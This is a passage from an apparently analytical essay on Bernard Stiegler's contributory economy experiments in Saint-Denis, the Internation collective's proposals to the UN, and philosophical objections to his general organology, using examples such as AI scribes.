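1. **Field survey.** Researchers interview residents, associations, companies and officials to find out what people already know how to do and which problems they face. In 2017 they met more than sixty organisations and individuals. One was Taf et Maffé, a restaurant in Saint-Denis that employed 16 people who were returning to work and had turned the communal cooking of migrant workers' hostels into a professional kitchen.

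2. **Capacitation workshops.** One or two committed local people form a pilot group with IRI, define the problem more closely and recruit others. The workshop then combines what researchers, professionals and residents know about it.

3. **Scripting.** When a workshop has produced knowledge that others could use, its members write a scenario for an economic activity, with alternating periods of paid learning and employment.

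4. **Labelling.** A local body debates how to measure the knowledge involved and decides whether to adopt the scenario. Jobs that follow it can then carry the label "contributory".

IRI says that survey interviewers sometimes have to introduce theoretical ideas that help residents understand what is affecting them. This may be useful to residents, but it makes interviewers more likely to find the problems Stiegler's theory predicts. IRI describes the scripting and labelling stages only in general terms and gives no example of a scenario that has completed them.

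The best-known workshop began differently, because a doctor brought the problem to IRI.

### The contributory clinic

Marie-Claude Bossière, a child psychiatrist in the area, was worried about small children spending too much time on screens. With IRI she set up the "contributory clinic" at the Pierre-Sémard centre in Saint-Denis, a public health centre for mothers and young children. It started in 2017, and she has directed its research with Maël Montévil. Parents, the centre's staff and researchers meet regularly to compare experiences and try new habits at home. The meetings are partly modelled on mutual-aid groups, and the organisers try not to treat the parents as patients.

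IRI cites the French cohort study ELFE, in which half of children under two watched television every day. Children who had more screen time at two had more problems with sleep, learning and attention at three and at five and a half. This is a correlation, and hardship at home could contribute to both the screen time and the problems. The organisers noticed that simply telling parents to turn screens off seemed to have no effect. This fits Stiegler's idea of adoption, in which people need knowledge of their own to use a pharmakon safely.

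From 2022 to June 2025, IRI and the city of Saint-Denis turned the clinic's experience into a course of nine sessions called "Raisonnons nos écrans", roughly "let's use our screens sensibly". The French government's office for combating drugs and addiction paid for it. Participants heard about child development, how apps hold attention, and Freud's distinction between desire and drive. They also acted out family scenes to examine how they used screens.

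Over six courses, 55 child-care and health professionals and 34 parents took part. Beforehand, 65% of the health professionals and 80% of the families told the organisers they did not know enough to deal with the subject. Afterwards, 90% of all participants felt well enough equipped. Some also reported less screen time and more consistent rules at home.

IRI and the city produced a guide for parents, *Bien grandir dans un monde d'écrans* ("growing up well in a world of screens"), which residents received by post. In May 2024 parents from the course founded an association, En Veille, with professionals and researchers. It holds parents' cafés and plans its public work in French, Arabic and English. En Veille is better evidence of capacitation than the survey answers, because these parents began teaching others and continued after the funded course ended.

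In July 2025 France banned screens for children under three in nurseries and other child-care settings. IRI sees the ban as confirming the direction it took years earlier. The ban suggests that officials shared the clinic's concern, but it isn't evidence that the clinic's method works, because a nursery can remove screens without anyone learning anything. The method matters beyond screens because IRI intends to reuse it in its planned AI clinic.

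### Kitchens and classrooms

In the contributory kitchens, people met to cook in bulk, shared the cost and took the food home. The 22 sessions held from January 2024 had 128 participants, who made almost 1,000 portions, more than half of them vegetarian, at between €0.70 and €2 each. Fifteen other local organisations helped to supply ingredients, lead sessions or arrange deliveries. The figures in IRI's report for 2025 are the same as those for 2024, so the sessions had probably stopped or were at least no longer being counted.

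IRI also built a recipe website where cooks could swap one ingredient for another, see how the nutritional score changed and fill in a tasting sheet. According to IRI, the site was finished too late for general use in the kitchens, and organisers entered too few tasting sheets for analysis. A sociologist from a university laboratory observed the workshops. She sorted what people did into learning, socialising, culture and knowledge, and noted that some women had become "ambassadors" who encouraged others. She did not measure whether participants cooked differently at home.

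The school project used Luanti, a free game engine similar to Minecraft. For four years from autumn 2020, architects and teachers helped pupils redesign their playgrounds, nearby public spaces and parts of the Olympic athletes' village. A class visited the site, surveyed the people who used it, drew a plan and built a model in the game. Pupils then presented their proposals to local officials and designers, who could select ideas that were technically possible and affordable. One group from La Courneuve wanted to "feminise" its neighbourhood, and another imagined a fairy-tale park.

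IRI thought it very important that pupils do "useful" work, which local decision-makers would know about and take into account. Its reports for 2024 and 2025 describe the presentations but don't mention any pupil's design being built. The project is still running, but it moved to Clichy-sous-Bois, outside Plaine Commune, in September 2024. In early 2026 IRI won European funding to develop the game into a tool for public consultation.

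### The ECO, a local currency

The ECO project came closest to paying people for contributions. Solidéo, the public company that delivered the venues for the 2024 Olympics, helped fund it. In 2023, IRI, Plaine Commune and the consultancy Odyssée founded an association to run it, with IRI as president. Members could use an app to spend ecos, each worth one euro, at participating businesses.

French law requires the operator of a local currency to keep euros in a bank account so that members can exchange their money back. If the association created 10 ecos to reward someone, it would have no euros to back them, so somebody else had to supply €10. The charity Fondation de France paid for the first rewards. IRI hoped to find more money by showing funders the environmental and social benefits, and by letting others use members' data under the association's control.

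The association began offering rewards in May 2024. Members could earn 10 ecos for having an appliance repaired, 7 for joining a litter collection, and 5 for taking part in a series of cooking sessions or eating a vegetarian meal at a participating restaurant. By the end of the year the association had paid 20 rewards, worth 285 ecos. IRI admits that this was below its projections and gives several reasons. To spend ecos, people had to join and commit to buying at least 5 a month. Many found the app's way of confirming an action confusing, and the idea needed a lot of explaining in person.

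The currency as a whole had 650 individual members and 105 businesses at the end of 2024. They made about 50 payments a week, averaging 10.75 ecos, or roughly €5 a week for each business. Plaine Commune tried to help by offering each of its 2,100 employees a 30-eco voucher. By comparison, the eusko in the French Basque Country has about 5,000 individual members and 1,200 businesses or associations, and after ten years their subscriptions covered about three-quarters of its costs. The ECO had no time to grow to that size before Solidéo's funding ended. The association held its last general meeting in June 2025, and a court ordered its liquidation on 18 December. The company that had developed the app also went into liquidation.

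### Whether anyone received contributory income

Without the legal exemption, nobody appears to have received contributory income. IRI calls the ECO rewards a "prototype" of that income, but the 20 rewards may not have gone to 20 different people, and 285 ecos would have supported Nadia for less than a week.

The rewards also worked differently from contributory income, which was meant to give people months to learn and then a job in which to use what they had learned. The ECO association paid for single actions, some of which were purchases. A discount on a vegetarian meal doesn't pay anyone to develop knowledge, though it may be good for the environment. The cooking sessions were closer to the original idea, but 5 ecos would not have replaced an afternoon's wages.

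After the liquidation, IRI concluded that a new fund should prioritize workshops and spend less on the currency. It also said that, under current law, such a fund would have to pay people through employment contracts with social-security contributions. That might be a sensible way to continue, but it would give up the defining feature of contributory income, which was to pay people outside employment.

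### What the workshops can and cannot prove

IRI's *Rapport d'activité 2018* (2019) states a long-term aim of involving all the area's residents, but the workshops reached far fewer. Those who came were mostly volunteers, who were probably more willing than their neighbours to change their habits. Without a comparison group, IRI could not tell whether parents on the screen course cut screen time because of the course, because their children grew older or because the subject was in the news. IRI also collected the results itself, from people who had just spent nine sessions with the organisers and may have reported what they thought the organisers hoped to hear.

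Politics makes the larger experiment hard to judge as well. In 2020 Mathieu Hanotin succeeded Braouezec, who had received the minister's letter, as president of Plaine Commune. Within a few weeks, in August, Stiegler, the philosopher behind the income, died. The local authority did not abandon the project, and it helped to found the ECO association three years later. But the experiment's failure to pay the income may reflect a lack of political support more than a fault in the idea.

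IRI presents its method as action research, in which people study a situation while changing it. On this approach, the organisers cannot fix the treatment beforehand and compare it with a control, because the participants are supposed to invent it. Residents take part as researchers, and IRI publishes the work as it proceeds so that others can criticise it. This is a good reason for having no control group in the clinic's first years, when nobody knew what might help, but a weaker one for a course that IRI had run six times in much the same form. By then the city could have offered places by lottery and asked the families on the waiting list the same questions.

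Centre Hospitalier de Saint-Denis' *Evaluate a Local Program to Reduce the Risky Use of Screens* registers a trial of this kind, called EPURE, with 290 planned participants. Researchers will first interview parents who stopped their child's exposure to screens before the age of three, and will use what they learn to design a programme. They will then randomly assign families to the programme or to ordinary advice. In early 2026 the registry listed the trial as not yet enrolling.

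The registry entry does not name IRI, but IRI describes EPURE as a direct continuation of the clinic and says it has helped supervise the protocol since December 2024. IRI is making a video for the programme with En Veille, whose parents will then lead two small-group workshops for each family. Both organisations also contributed to the questionnaire that will measure the results. Random assignment will remove much of the doubt about volunteers, but the results will still rely on parents' reports, and those who attend workshops will know they are in the programme.

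Families who receive only advice and have not improved after two months will move into the programme, so the comparison will be clearest at two months and harder to interpret at six. The hospital will also exclude parents who don't speak French, although En Veille set out to reach some of them in Arabic and English.

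## The Internation collective's proposals, 2018 to 2021

Stiegler wanted the United Nations to organise many local experiments like IRI's in Plaine Commune. In September 2018 he and Hans Ulrich Obrist, the director of the Serpentine Galleries in London, founded a group to work out how, later called the Internation collective. Its proposals range from money for local experiments to new axioms for computer science.

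### A letter to the Secretary-General

The founders met on 22 September at a debate on the future of work that Obrist had arranged at the Serpentine. Twelve days earlier the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called on governments to act faster on climate change, and the group set out to answer him. On 11 November 2019 Obrist and Stiegler sent their *Letter to António Guterres* on behalf of 52 members, including mathematicians, lawyers, doctors and artists.

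The collective thought that governments and companies lacked both a theory and the will to act. In their *General Introduction*, Stiegler, Vignola and Azar argue that industrial economies still rely on models that are borrowed from Newton's mechanics and leave out entropy. This diagnosis is doubtful. The economist Arthur Pigou explained in 1920 how a tax could make polluters pay for the harm they do, and governments that reject carbon taxes usually object to the cost rather than the theory.

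Obrist and Stiegler asked to present their work at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, around 10 January 2020, the centenary of the League of Nations. The collective held its press conference at the Geneva Press Club instead. In its press kit, *Elements of a Response to António Guterres and Greta Thunberg* (2020), it counted 60 members, listed invited partners such as Youth for Climate, Extinction Rebellion and the free-software association Framasoft, and hoped that UN staff and Geneva officials would also come. Later in 2020 the collective published its work as *Bifurquer*, which Daniel Ross translated into English in 2021 as *Bifurcate*. The book opens with the letter to Guterres and a message of support from the novelist J. M. G. Le Clézio, but its table of contents lists no reply from the UN.

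### What Mauss meant by "internation"

The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss coined the word "internation" in 1920, in manuscripts about the new League of Nations. He was a socialist, but he disagreed with the many Marxists who wanted internationalism to dissolve nations into what he called an "a-nation". He also opposed nationalism, which closes a nation off from the others. In an internation, nations would cooperate and remain different.

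The collective extended the idea to places of every size, from a household to the whole biosphere. *Towards the Internation* defines an internation as an agreement between localities to invent and test a new economic model. The collective insists that a locality has no fixed identity and stays alive by exchanging things and ideas with other places. It also recognises the danger in praising the local, since people whose town is in decline may look for a scapegoat.

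### A network of laboratories

Under the plan, the UN would publish a call for tenders and provide the funding. Residents, businesses, associations and officials from each territory would apply together. The successful territories would become laboratories, where academics and inhabitants studied local problems with the method IRI used in Plaine Commune. In *L'archipel des vivants*, Stiegler (2020) pictured them as an archipelago.

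The idea began with schools. Before 2014, Stiegler suggested to the office of Vincent Peillon, the French education minister, that researchers study the effects of computers and software before schools received them. The office replied that neither the minister nor the teachers could wait, because pupils were already bringing smartphones to class. Stiegler then proposed doing the research in the schools. For example, philosophers of mathematics could study how algorithms change mathematical theories while working with teachers and their classes.

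The collective makes the same reply to climate scientists who say the time for preliminary research has passed. The reply is a good one for cooking or appliance repair, where a failed trial does little harm, but it is less convincing for a power grid, where a mistake can last for decades.

Obrist and Stiegler wanted the laboratories to find activities that were sustainable, solvent and desirable, and that other places could reproduce. Reproducibility is the easiest of these to check. If a clinic in Dublin copied the one in Saint-Denis, researchers could see whether parents there also began teaching others. But the collective holds that knowledge is always local and singular, so its members could blame a failed copy on differences between the two cities. For a fair test, each laboratory would have to state in advance which parts of its method should work elsewhere.

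### Who would choose and judge them

The internation would launch, support and evaluate the experiments, starting from a new scientific institution. The collective took its model from Albert Einstein, who wrote in 1922 of an "International of Science". Einstein had at first welcomed the League's committee on intellectual cooperation, but he found that scholars and artists gave in to nationalism more readily than politicians did. The collective concluded from the century since then that scientists can also become too dependent on the market.

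Michał Krzykawski, Edoardo Toffoletto and Stiegler set out five principles for such institutions. The central one is that they should be "metastable", a term from physics. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below 0°C until something disturbs it, and then it freezes at once. An institution should withstand small shocks and be able to take a new form after a large one. It should also work with other institutions, act through local ones and decide by argument.

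These principles are too general to settle who would appoint the members, or what would happen if a government opposed a laboratory that its citizens wanted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the collective admires, has rules for such things. Governments help nominate its authors, and they approve its summaries line by line.

### Accounts that penalise entropy

The collective did not trust companies and banks to change their investments voluntarily, because shareholders could punish any that tried. It therefore called for binding accounting standards that would penalise entropy in firms, regions and whole economies.

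Montévil and his co-authors explain in the same book that such a standard, taken literally, would give absurd results. Destroying all life might reduce the entropy produced on Earth, and a severe ice age would lower the planet's entropy while killing most living things. Accountants would instead have to penalise particular kinds of damage, such as lost species or wasted metal.

Clément Morlat and colleagues worked out the accounting in more detail. Residents in each local workshop would choose indicators of what they valued. Delegates from all the workshops would compare these indicators and agree on common accounts for the territory. National statisticians would then add a "satellite account", a set of tables that is linked to the main national accounts and can include things without a price. European rules already let each country create as many satellite accounts as it needs, and the UN's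 system could eventually connect them.

Suppose 100 households each pay €60 to repair a washing machine instead of €400 for a new one made in their country. Together they spend €6,000 rather than €40,000, and GDP falls unless they spend the difference on something else. A satellite account could record, alongside the €6,000, that the 100 machines are still in use and that 15 residents have learned to repair them.

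However, a satellite account leaves the manufacturer's profits and taxes unchanged, so the proposal lacks the binding force the collective says is essential. To penalise waste, a government would have to put a price on each discarded machine, as a carbon tax does for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Morlat and colleagues avoid adding different workshops' values together because they want several ways of judging value to coexist. That protects local judgement but makes it hard for an international body to say which territory has done better.

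Others have taken related ideas further. Alexandre Rambaud, an accounting researcher who took part in the collective's symposium in December 2019, helped develop a method called CARE. A company that uses it treats the people and ecosystems it relies on as a debt, and must budget for their upkeep before declaring a profit. Some French businesses have tested it. The UN adopted a standard for ecosystem accounts in 2021, and its 2025 revision of the national accounts treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. Statisticians had been working towards these changes since the 1990s, so they are not evidence of the collective's influence.

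### A web for interpretation and debate

The collective also wanted a web that helps people interpret and argue. According to *Another Social Network is Possible!* (Halpin and Lovink, 2022), Stiegler worked on alternative social networks from 2011 to 2014, while he was involved with the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the web's technical standards, and with Unlike Us, a network of critics. Hui and Halpin's group-based network was one result.

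In *Bifurcate*, Alombert, Vincent Puig and Stiegler add a principle for the design of data. Algorithms would process whatever can usefully be counted, but some fields would be reserved for judgements that people have to discuss. Computer scientists and engineers would build the system with the communities that used it. Their technical model is SGML, the document standard from which the web's language, HTML, developed. SGML lets a group define its own type of document and the parts it must contain. Housing advisers, for instance, could require every piece of advice to include a legal source and a space for objections.

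The designers would want the system to reveal differences of interpretation that an average would hide. Revealing them is a weak measure of success, since any comment section can show disagreement. A more informative test would be whether, after using the system, the advisers gave better advice or could state an opponent's case more accurately.

People outside the collective have built software of this kind. In 2015, officials and volunteers in Taiwan began using one such program, Polis, in a consultation on how to regulate Uber. Participants vote on one another's short statements. Using standard statistics, the program groups people who vote alike, then displays the statements that divide the groups and those that win support in all of them.

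### New foundations for computer science

The collective's most ambitious proposal was to rebuild theoretical computer science so that it made room for the "incalculable". In April 2020 an informal online group was preparing proposals that the collective hoped would influence the European Union's research policy.

Montévil and his co-authors make the case by comparing two definitions of information. In Shannon's theory, an unlikely message carries more information than a likely one. If the letter q makes up 1% of a text and letters occur independently, each q carries −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, so a page of nothing but q carries a great deal. In Andrei Kolmogorov's theory, the information in a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The page of q carries almost none by this definition, because a short program can print it, while a page of random letters carries the most.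 A page by the playwright Corneille therefore contains less information than the page of q by Shannon's measure, and less than the random page by Kolmogorov's.

The example shows that neither quantity measures meaning, as Shannon pointed out, but it does not support the conclusion of Montévil and his co-authors that the idea of information contradicts itself. The two theories measure different things, and their results agree closely on average for long messages from a source with known probabilities.

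Computer scientists have also studied the limits of calculation since 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. The collective uses "incalculable" differently, for things such as decisions about what is worth doing. Programmers can leave those decisions to people without any new axioms, as Wikipedia does with discussion pages that run on an ordinary database.

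### Whether local knowledge can do what calculation cannot

The book's title comes from mathematics, where a bifurcation is a point at which a small change alters how a whole system behaves. For example, a ruler pressed from both ends stays straight until the force reaches a certain level, then bends to one side. The collective uses the word for a new departure that past data gave no reason to expect. Its proposals depend on the claim that people produce such departures by practising and sharing knowledge in a particular place, and that algorithms cannot produce them.

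Montévil and his co-authors support this claim with three arguments. First, Galileo supposed that an object keeps moving at the same speed if nothing acts on it, which he could not have inferred from data because nobody on Earth had seen it happen. Second, equal rights departed from the facts of unequal societies and could not be inferred from them. Third, evolution creates functions nobody could have listed beforehand, so there is no complete set of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

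It is false as a claim about where new ideas come from. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. Galileo rolled balls down slopes and reasoned about what would happen without friction. A program can also extrapolate from measurements to an ideal case, so his example doesn't show that calculation is powerless.

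The argument about rights is stronger, but it concerns authority rather than originality. A language model can draft a charter of equal rights, but the charter becomes law only when people with the authority to do so adopt it. Those people have reasons to want that authority for themselves, even if the model's draft is better.

A more modest version of the claim is that no algorithm can use knowledge that nobody has recorded. A parent in Saint-Denis, for example, may know which neighbour can calm a toddler. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point in 1945, when he argued that central planners could never gather everything people know about their own circumstances. The collective blames Hayek for reducing knowledge to market information, but on this point his argument supports theirs. Hayek relied on prices to coordinate what people know, while the collective relies on discussion,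 and neither remedy requires that machines be unable to invent.

If the strong claim is false, the laboratories are still worth having. Someone has to find out whether an idea works in a given town, whoever or whatever thought of it, and residents may learn from the trial. An international body could still compare results. Penalties for pollution and waste don't depend on the claim, but the argument for entering local knowledge in the accounts as the only source of novelty would fail. Statisticians could still record skills for other reasons, such as a town's need for people who can cope when a service stops working. The debating web would still be useful, since people who must live under a decision need to understand one another's objections. The new computer science would lose most of its justification.

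### After Stiegler's death

The pandemic reached Europe within weeks of the Geneva meeting. In a foreword dated 9 April 2020, the collective presented its proposals as a plan for rebuilding after the pandemic. Stiegler died that August. He had been planning a journal issue on the collective with the cultural theorist Ryan Bishop, according to Bishop and Ross in *Technics, Time and the Internation*. A later special section on the collective opens with the article *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*.

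Several associations have continued his work. In December 2019 the collective presented the Association of Friends of the Thunberg Generation, which was meant to replace Ars Industrialis and bring researchers together with young climate activists. Les Cahiers du Net describes the group Épokhè as the continuation of Ars Industrialis. Organoesis is another successor.

Parts of the programme have gone ahead on a small scale. From 2021 the European Union funded Networking Ecologically Smart Territories, a staff exchange project that connected researchers interested in Stiegler's approach. The project came closer to the archipelago than anything in Plaine Commune alone, but it paid for researchers to travel and work together, whereas the collective had asked for a worldwide competition between territories. The collective's ideas got furthest in France, but France never granted the legal exemption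 for contributory income.

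## Philosophical objections to general organology and the replies

Stiegler's confused use of entropy and the limited results from Plaine Commune weaken parts of his programme, but his theory of three kinds of organ does not depend on either. Other critics have attacked that theory directly, including what it counts as technology.

### Sensors that record what nobody experienced

The American media theorist Mark Hansen agrees with Stiegler that people and technology develop together. But Stiegler argued from recordings, such as discs and films, which preserve what a person heard or saw, or could have. Hansen (2017) objects in *Bernard Stiegler, Philosopher of Desire?* that Stiegler therefore understands technology's influence on the mind only as memory of something a person could have experienced.

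A watch that measures its wearer's pulse all night doesn't fit this description. It takes thousands of readings that nobody consciously experiences, and may warn the wearer of an irregular heartbeat he never felt. Hansen's *Les media du XXIe siècle* describes the newest media as connecting sensors automatically, including sensors in the body, without addressing human subjects. People learn what the sensors found only afterwards, if at all, and Hansen's *Feed-Forward* is named after this process. Stiegler knew that digital devices work faster than consciousness. But Hansen (2012) argues in *Technics beyond the temporal object* that Stiegler still asked only how they affect conscious experience, even though consciousness is one of several processes that run at different speeds.

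*An ‘exemplary contemporary technical object’* (2016) traces much of this dispute to the two men's different interpretations of Simondon on individuation. Organology can study the watch whichever interpretation is better. The wearer may pay less attention to how he feels, his doctor has to sort real warnings from false alarms, and an insurer may ask for the data. None of this requires the data to resemble a memory. But this reply means that Stiegler can no longer define every technology as tertiary retention, and his experiment with the record played twice then supports less of the theory than he thought.

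Andrés Vaccari had reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Unweaving the Program* (2009). He objects that Stiegler models all technology on writing, so that cinema and archives get long discussions while weaving, perfume-making and water wheels seem unimportant. People mainly want a water wheel to grind grain, though it may also preserve some of its builder's knowledge. Vaccari adds that objects do not remember anything by themselves, so a society has to spend much time and energy teaching people to read its texts and use its tools correctly. Stiegler accepted this last point, since he wrote that tertiary retentions are active only when people practise them.

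### Whether there is one technology or many

Yuk Hui thinks Stiegler inherited a European assumption that there is only one kind of technics, with the same functions in every culture. Hui rejects this assumption in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016). *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui, 2017) presents the problem as an antinomy, Kant's term for two opposed claims that both seem well founded. The first claim is that technology is universal, because people everywhere store memory outside the body and free their organs for other work. The second is that there are many technologies, because each culture's view of the cosmos makes some techniques possible and limits others.

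Hui calls these "cosmotechnics", which he defines as the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities such as making tools or art. One of his examples is the butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, who has used the same knife for nineteen years. Ordinary butchers hack at bones and need a new knife every month, but he passes the blade through the gaps between the joints. He attributes this to following the Dao, the way of things, which he cares about more than skill. An observer who recorded only that the knife extends the hand would miss what the butcher thinks he is doing, and probably why he cuts as he does.

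The objection challenges Stiegler's use of Leroi-Gourhan, who explained local differences between tools mainly by the natural environment. Hui argues that social and metaphysical conditions also affect what people make and how fast their techniques change. Vaccari mentions a related criticism from Leroi-Gourhan's colleagues, who noted that people often reject a technology because it conflicts with how their culture represents the world.

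However, Pavanini's *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective* quotes a passage in which Hui accepts that artificial organs extend the body everywhere and denies only that they have the same meaning in every cosmology. Organology could therefore treat a cosmology as part of the social level, along with schools and laws. Pavanini would probably find this too simple, since he reads Hui as saying that a culture's moral order and its picture of the cosmos first take shape through technical activity. But this relation between culture and technical activity is transductive, so Hui's account extends Stiegler's method more than it refutes it.

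Hui's criticism is more damaging to Stiegler's history, which runs from the Greek alphabet through European notation to Hollywood. The same device can have different effects in other places. Many people who type Chinese by spelling its sounds in Latin letters forget how to write characters they can still read, whereas English typists rarely forget how to form a letter. This difference comes from the scripts, so it is not evidence about cosmology. To support Hui's stronger claim, researchers would have to compare communities that use the same script and software but hold different views of what learning is for.

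### One device with several uses

Postphenomenologists distrust theories about technology in general and prefer to study particular devices in use. Don Ihde, the American philosopher who founded the approach, calls devices "multistable" because the same device can have different uses and meanings. An umbrella can serve as a weapon, and a totem pole may end up as a museum exhibit. Ihde and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek criticise Heidegger and Jacques Ellul for writing as if technology were a single force that swept everyone along. They could make the same complaint about Stiegler when he moves quickly from a television set to the fate of the human mind.

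A hospital's AI scribe is multistable in Ihde's sense, meaning that it can have different uses and meanings for different people. The doctor may see it as a typist, the finance office as a source of billing codes, and a nervous patient as a microphone. A lawyer may one day use its transcript as evidence. Any single judgment about how scribes affect medicine would leave out most of these roles.

Stiegler's definitions allow for such differences better than his tone suggests. An object counts as tertiary retention because of what people do with it, whatever its shape or material, and "pharmakon" describes a relationship, which can differ between two users of the same device. Stiegler also notices that a person can put a device to a new use only if she can imagine one, and that the tools she grew up with affect that ability. Ihde's examples leave this out. A doctor who has written hundreds of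 notes can treat the scribe's version as a rough draft to question, while one who has never written a note has fewer ways to use the same software.

Verbeek describes people and devices as merging in special cases such as implants, whereas Stiegler thinks people have been merged with their tools since the first stone tools. If Stiegler is right, researchers who watch a person use a device should also find out how earlier devices shaped that person. Postphenomenologists are right to criticize Stiegler for rarely doing such observation himself.

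### Whose organ, and for what

A heart has a function because an organism needs its blood to circulate. If a scribe or a video platform is an organ, someone should be able to say what its function is and which organism it belongs to. Canguilhem, the source of the phrase "general organology", cast doubt on this in a 1955 lecture, arguing that a society is not an organism. Doctors may disagree about how to treat a patient, but they agree that the aim is health, while citizens disagree about the aim itself.

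Stiegler's defenders can point out that *organon* meant a tool before it meant a part of the body, so it was biologists who borrowed the word. But a tool gets its function from the purposes of the people who make and use it, and those people may want different things. Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of function that don't rely on anyone's purposes.

Larry Wright prepared the way for the selected-effects account of function in 1973, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it. On this view, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to preserve the trait. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so a heart that thumps without pumping is defective.

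Something similar happens to software. A video platform shows two versions of its ranking program to different viewers and keeps whichever holds their attention longer. After years of this, the program's function is to hold attention, even if the company says it is to inform people. The selected-effects account therefore applies to AI too, but it has implications Stiegler would not want. An AI scribe that hospitals bought because it raised their income would count as working properly even if trainees never learned to reason.

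Several kinds of selection also act on the same product, such as an AI scribe. Training preserves the settings that score well on the maker's measure, the maker keeps the versions that sell, and the hospital renews its contract if the scribe saves time. The scribe can therefore have three conflicting functions, and an ability that appeared by accident has no function.

Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account in 1975. On this view, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, whatever the part's history. This account is easy to apply to AI, but only because the analyst chooses the capacity. Even the heart's thumping has a function if the analyst chooses a doctor's ability to diagnose heart disease. An AI scribe may improve a hospital's capacity to bill while damaging its capacity to train doctors, and Cummins gives no reason to care more about one capacity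 than the other.

A 2009 proposal by Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno comes closer to what Stiegler needs. They argued that a part has a function when it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part, as a heart and a body maintain each other. A profession can work like this. Doctors learn to reason partly by writing notes, and some of them later teach trainees to do the same. An AI scribe that broke this cycle would harm the profession by a standard that no outside analyst chose.

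A profession's survival is not always good for other people. Printing replaced most hand copying of books, and few readers would want to go back. A guild can survive for centuries by overcharging its customers. Biology can help describe how technical objects and institutions depend on one another, but it cannot determine which institutions deserve to survive. People have to decide that, as Canguilhem thought. Stiegler could accept this conclusion, since he wanted users to set the rules for their tools, but he would then have to defend his aims as political choices rather than as a diagnosis of society's health.

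### The animal that Epimetheus forgot

The first volume of *Technics and Time* is subtitled *The Fault of Epimetheus*, after a myth in Plato's *Protagoras*. Epimetheus hands out fur, claws and speed to the animals, then discovers he has nothing left for humans. His brother Prometheus steals fire and technical skill from the gods to make up for the mistake. In Stiegler's reading, as Hansen explains it, humans have no essence of their own and become human through technology.

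In *A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept*, Erkan places Stiegler in a long line of thinkers who considered the human being unfinished. The German anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, for instance, described tools and institutions as substitutes for organs that people lack. Critics can reply that human ancestors were not helpless, since they walked well, lived in groups and learned from one another. Vaccari cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains the growth of human culture by people's ability to understand others as beings with intentions, which other apes largely lack. Tomasello's account contradicts the myth, which traces culture to something humans lack.

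Stiegler's case is better without the myth of Epimetheus. The primatologist Richard Wrangham has argued that human ancestors evolved smaller teeth and guts after they began to cook, because they no longer needed large ones. Archaeologists dispute how early cooking began. If Wrangham is right, humans became poorly equipped to live on raw food because they used fire, and did not take up fire to repair a defect. Such dependence follows from using a tool successfully. Critics of AI therefore have to show more than dependence, since few people would call cooking a loss.

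### Whether users are as passive as Stiegler thought

Researchers in cultural studies, such as Stuart Hall and Ien Ang, emphasised that audiences interpret what they watch and may resist its message. For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway interviewed women in an American town who read large numbers of romance novels. Many told her that reading let them claim time for themselves from husbands and children, a purpose the publishers had not designed the books for.

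Hansen (2004), in *'Realtime Synthesis' and the Différance of the Body*, explains why Stiegler could not rely on readers to free themselves through clever interpretation. If media help form the minds that interpret them, change has to come from the technology. One possibility was digital tools that let viewers divide up a continuous film, and IRI later built one, Lignes de temps. Erkan makes the harsher charge that Stiegler turns every exercise of freedom into alienation, which leaves no way to measure how much freedom people have lost.

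The charge fits Stiegler's earlier books better than his later ones. Hansen notices a change in the mid-2000s, when Stiegler stopped describing a purely passive audience and began to write about people who could help restore what they had lost. In *Proletarianization, Deproletarianization, and the Rise of the Amateur*, Dillet (2017) connects that recovery with the amateur, someone who practises an art for love of it. The parents who founded En Veille are a practical example.

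Stiegler tended to expect recovery only where someone had organised it, whereas Radway's readers managed it with cheap paperbacks. He could also dismiss satisfied users by saying that they had adapted to the drug. That may sometimes be true, but a theorist who discounts every favourable report makes his theory impossible to contradict. It is fairer to test what people can do without the tool than to argue over whether their satisfaction is genuine.

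### What would count against the theory

Vaccari's most damaging criticism is that Stiegler's terms are broad enough to fit anything. "Program", for example, covers television schedules, newspaper layouts, best-selling books and people's habits. Vaccari also suspects that Stiegler argues in a circle about ants, which leave chemical trails that guide other ants. Stiegler denies that the trails are technics, partly because no technical tendency shapes them, but he seems to recognise such a tendency only where technics already exists. "Pharmakon" raises a similar problem. A tool counts as a remedy if it helps people and as a poison if it hurts them, so no result could show that it was not a pharmakon.

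A general theory can survive this criticism if it leads to specific predictions that might fail. No single observation would refute natural selection either, but in 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a spur almost thirty centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue to match. Entomologists described one in 1903. Stiegler made few predictions that precise, apart from his forecasts about employment, but his theory suggests at least three about AI:

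1. **Rules change the effect on skill.** Suppose some hospitals require trainees to write their own notes before they see the scribe's, while others let them start from its draft. After two years, the trainees who wrote first should reason better unaided. If a large trial found no difference, even though trainees had followed the rules, it would count against the claim that institutions shape what a technical organ does to people.

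2. **Better drafts teach less.** Trainees who receive faultless drafts should learn less than trainees who have to find and correct mistakes. If both groups did equally well without the scribe, there would be much less reason to worry about a system whose target is exactly right.

3. **Control preserves variety.** Housing advisers who set their chatbot's rules and record their disagreements should continue to offer a wider range of sound advice than advisers who use the same model as supplied. If their advice became uniform just as quickly, contributory design would lose one of its main justifications.

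Researchers would have to fix the measures and the time limit beforehand. Otherwise, a defender could always say that the damage will appear later or in another skill. The second prediction is the most revealing, because the agent view gives no reason to expect it.

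## Large language models as collective memory, from 2022

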